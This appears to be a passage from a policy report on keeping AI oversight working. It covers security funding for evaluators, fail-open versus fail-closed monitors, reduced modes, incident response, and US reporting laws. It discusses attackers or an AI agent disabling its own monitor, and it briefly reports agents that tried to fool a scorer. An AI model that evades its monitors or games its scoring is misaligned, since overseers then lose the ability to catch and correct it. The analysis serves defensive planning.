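No government appears to have written security guidance specifically for AI evaluators. Evaluators could follow much of the advice for developers, but an evaluator may hold secrets from several competing companies, has to run models without their usual safeguards, and often has too few staff for a separate security team. Guidance for evaluators could set out what protection each kind of access requires, so that a group that tests only public models would not have to meet the same standard as one with access to unreleased models.

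### Who should pay for a small evaluator's security?

Security has large fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small organisation's budget. If two security specialists and regular outside testing cost $600,000 a year (an invented figure), they would take up 20% of the budget of an evaluator that spends $3 million a year, but 2% for one that spends $30 million. METR has not said what its changes cost.

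Fallon and Kieval explain that Syrian hospitals had trouble paying for protection partly because donors tended to see construction as development work, while the money available for Syria was for emergencies. Refortifying the most important hospitals in Idlib would have cost about $719,000, not much more than repairing the damage from one strike. Funders of AI evaluation could make a similar mistake if they pay for tests but treat security as overhead.

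Developers, governments and charitable donors are the obvious candidates to pay for an oversight system that can survive an attack. Developers have the most to lose from a leak and can easily afford it, but an evaluator that depends on their money may hesitate to criticise them. Governments could pay because the public benefits, although a rival state could then more easily accuse the evaluator of working for the governments that fund it. Charitable donors pose fewer conflicts, but they may lose interest.

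A developer could also let evaluators work on its own secure systems, which protects the model well because they never hold it. But the developer might then be able to watch the tests, alter the logs or cut off access before an unwelcome result, so evaluators would need to keep their own records elsewhere.

The best arrangement is probably a fund that developers pay into but someone else controls. Open-source software already has something similar. Large technology companies fund a project called Alpha-Omega, which supports the two security specialists who wrote PyPI's account of the LiteLLM attack. These companies depend on PyPI but do not run it. A fund for AI evaluators could charge each developer according to its size and give developers no say in who receives the money. It could also save money by paying for one security team to serve several evaluators. The evaluators should still keep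 separate accounts and systems, so that an intruder who got into the shared team could not reach all of them at once.

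## What should an AI system do when its monitor fails?

Even a well-defended monitor will sometimes stop working, so its operator has to decide in advance whether the AI system should keep running without it (failing open) or stop until the monitor is back (failing closed). Companies already use both approaches.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a guardrail that fails open. If the content filter on its Azure OpenAI service is down or too slow, the customer's request still goes through unfiltered, and the response includes an error message indicating that the filter didn't run. A customer who wants the system to fail closed has to write software that checks for this message and discards the answer.

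Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, mostly fails closed. In its "auto mode", a second AI model reviews the agent's actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, if the company's server checks an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. If the server doesn't review the session at all, Claude Code sends its own requests to a reviewing model. If auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, a person has to approve most actions. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026.

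The difference between the two products is reasonable, since an agent's mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's. But customers also build agents on Azure, and they may not know that the filter lets content through when it fails.

### Each choice rewards a different attacker

If an AI system keeps running when its monitor fails, anyone who wants it to do something the monitor would stop has a reason to disable the monitor. This could be a criminal misusing a model, an employee stealing data or the AI agent itself. If the system stops when its monitor fails, they gain little by disabling the monitor.

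If a monitor fails closed, attackers can stop the AI by disabling the monitor. An extortionist can then demand money to let the service resume, and a hostile state can disrupt whatever depends on it. The monitor may be a much easier target than the AI system itself. Attackers may not even have to break it. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) found that attackers could exploit a guardrail's false alarms to block legitimate users.

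Heavy traffic can have the same effect as a breakdown. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a product that checks each action an AI agent tries to take and records its decision before answering. When the product has too many requests, it rejects new ones, and the agent's software cannot distinguish this from an outage. Depending on a setting, the agent's software then either refuses the action or lets it run and writes a "gap marker", a record that the action ran without a decision. Reviewers can at least use gap markers to find which actions to examine afterwards.

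By default, the product lets the action run when the monitor fails, although its documentation recommends failing closed, which stops the action, wherever the product is supposed to block actions. When Shaw deliberately caused three kinds of fault during 17,810 requests, no action set to fail closed ran without a recorded approval. However, writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision under light use, and one customer could get only about 58 decisions a second. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so a company's servers could perform quite differently.

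### What do the outages cost?

A simple formula helps to compare the options:

yearly cost = N × T × L

where N is the number of outages a year, T is the length of each in hours, and L is the expected loss per hour. For a monitor that fails open, L is mostly the harm the AI might do unwatched. For one that fails closed, it is mostly lost work. A third option is a reduced mode, in which the AI continues with low-risk tasks only. All the numbers below are invented, and every outage lasts three hours.

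| What the AI does | Outages a year | Expected loss per hour | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps running (fails open) | 2 | $200,000 | $1.2 million |
| Stops (fails closed) | 10 | $50,000 | $1.5 million |
| Does low-risk tasks only | 6 | $30,000 | $540,000 |

An hour of failing closed costs a quarter as much as an hour of failing open. Failing closed still costs more over the year because the example assumes that a monitor that can stop the service attracts saboteurs, which leads to more outages. With fewer than eight outages a year, failing closed would cost less. A company should therefore lean towards failing closed if few people want to disrupt it or if its monitor is hard to reach.

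The length of the outages could also reverse the ranking. People notice when a service stops, but they may not notice for hours that a monitor has failed open. If those monitor outages averaged four hours, failing open would cost $1.6 million.

The weakest number is the $200,000 an hour, which could represent a 1% chance, each hour, of an accident that costs $20 million. This may be a fair estimate for an outage caused by a software fault, which would coincide with a dangerous action only by chance. But someone who disables a monitor in order to misuse the AI will act while the monitor is down. If one of the two outages is deliberate, and the chance of the $20 million loss rises to 10% an hour during that outage, the yearly cost of failing open is $6.6 million. For an AI system that could help someone kill many people, the possible loss is so large that failing open is very hard to justify.

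The reduced mode remains the cheapest of the three unless its hourly loss more than doubles, to about $67,000. That could happen if a task on the low-risk list turned out to be dangerous.

### How a reduced mode works

Someone has to write the list of permitted tasks before the monitor fails, and software that the AI cannot change has to enforce it. If the AI decided which tasks were low-risk, it would in effect be running unmonitored.

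*AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes a list of actions that a robot controlled by an AI model may still take when the software that authorises its tasks is unavailable. The robot rejects ordinary tasks but may perform a few emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. These actions also have conditions, presumably because even returning to a safe position can be dangerous if someone is in the way.

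*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) applies the idea to AI that manages computing infrastructure. The AI tests its proposed changes on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the facility. If the twin is unavailable, the AI must postpone any action that would increase power use, move computing work elsewhere or change how data travels.

Low-risk actions can add up to a harmful one. Reading a single file does little harm, but an agent that reads 10,000 during an outage may be collecting secrets for a thief, so the list should also limit how often the AI may take each action. Companies also need to test the reduced mode. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating companies' AI agents, argues that testers should check whether an agent fails safely as well as whether it completes its tasks.

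### Coding agents, hospitals and power grids

A coding agent can usually pause when its monitor fails. Its users lose a few hours, and the unfinished code is still there when the monitor returns. The main exception is an agent halfway through a change, such as moving a database, where an abrupt stop could leave the data unusable. Such an agent should have a way to finish or undo the current step before it stops. Apart from such cases, there is little reason to let a coding agent run unmonitored.

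Stopping may itself do harm in a hospital. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes a monitoring system for robots that fails closed by default, but acknowledges that this could cause failures in time-critical operations. The same problem would arise with an AI that adjusts a patient's medication. The safest response would probably be to keep the patient on the last dose a doctor approved and call a nurse. An AI that only suggests diagnoses is easier to deal with. In the eye clinic from the German threat model, the hospital could switch off the suggestions and keep the scanner running if enough doctors were available to read the scans unaided.

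A power grid allows less time. Operators must balance supply and demand continuously, so an AI that froze its settings could become dangerous as demand changed. Control would have to pass quickly to conventional software and human operators. They can take over only if the company has kept that software working and its staff have practised using it, which costs money every year and looks wasteful until it is needed. This spending also works as deterrence by denial, because an attacker who disables the monitor no longer causes a blackout.

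### When does a monitor count as failed?

A monitor that is an AI model may get worse without stopping. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that AI services typically degrade instead of going offline, so firms should decide in advance how many errors they will tolerate before switching to a fallback. In tests, the monitor in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* missed 38.7% of rule violations while running as configured. It detected people too close to the robot in only about a quarter of cases. An alarm that goes off only when the monitor stops would have revealed neither problem.

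An operator that plants test events could treat the monitor as failed if it misses more than, say, one in 20 of them. Without a fixed limit, staff under pressure to keep the service running will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

### What to do after an alarm

The steps below suit most serious alarms. If pausing the AI would cause little disruption, its operator should reverse the first two steps, pausing the AI before confirming the alarm.

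1. Confirm the alarm through a second channel. The engineers' screens looked normal during the Triton attack, so the check should use information that does not pass through the suspect system.
2. Restrict the AI. The UK's AISI contained its incident within about an hour by stopping the tests, isolating the machines and cutting off its own staff's access to the most capable models. In May, METR turned off nearly all its public services before it knew how far the attack had gone. Evaluators can afford such broad shutdowns more easily than hospitals can.
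3. Preserve the records. After the March theft, METR made a complete copy of the researcher's laptop before wiping it. Investigators should not assume that the surviving log is complete. In one of Shaw's experiments, a database confirmed entries before it had stored them safely, and crashes wiped out seven decisions. The tamper-evident log still passed every check, because a log that has lost its newest entries is shorter but consistent. A recorded approval also does not prove that the action took place, since thousands of decisions in Shaw's tests arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting.
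4. Find the cause, and look for other cases of it. AISI reviewed every run of its test, combining automated scans with expert analysis, and began auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour.
5. Restore the monitor from a trusted copy made before the intrusion, replace every password and key it held, and test it before the AI returns to full operation. Restoring too early can bring the fault back, as METR found when it reopened a service in May without noticing the flaw in it.
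6. Have outsiders check the work. The people who ran the failed monitor may overlook the same thing twice, and they have a reason to declare the problem solved.
7. Tell the people affected, then the public. METR alerted the AI company whose credits the thief was using and kept it informed. AISI worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had dealt with. Public disclosure can wait until the repairs are finished, though a long wait leaves others exposed to the same attack. METR published its account of the March theft at the end of August.

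### Would a developer have to report a lost monitor?

Three US states have set deadlines for developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents".

| State | Deadline | When the deadline starts to run |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it |
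| Illinois, under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred |

The California rule is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online collection of AI legislation. The New York rule is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois deadline and date come from two law firm summaries. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the deadline, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the date.

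Losing a monitor would usually not count as a critical safety incident under the four-part definition that California and New York share. The first three parts cover theft of, changes to, or unauthorised access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true; and loss of control of a model. The first and third apply only if someone is killed or injured. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

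A criminal or foreign government that disabled a monitor would therefore not trigger a report unless serious harm followed, and neither would a software fault that left an AI unwatched for a week. A model that openly disabled its own monitor might not trigger one either. It is debatable whether the fourth part would cover agents like OpenAI's, which tried to fool a scorer in July. The test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, but lawyers could argue over whether a scorer is a "control" and how much the behaviour raised the risk of catastrophe. Only developers have a duty to report, so an evaluator such as METR would not have to report an attack on itself.

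New York nearly had a broader rule. A bill introduced in the New York State Legislature in 2025 also listed "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That could have covered the loss of an important monitor before anyone was hurt. The bill still included this category when lawmakers passed it that June, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version replaced the list with California's definition. The change spares developers from following two definitions, but it removed the part most useful for protecting oversight.

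Other companies may learn little even from reported incidents. California and New York exempt the reports from public-records laws. Each state will publish anonymised, combined information once a year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. If one developer reported that an attacker had found a flaw in a monitoring tool, other developers using it could wait many months for an official account, which might not name the tool.
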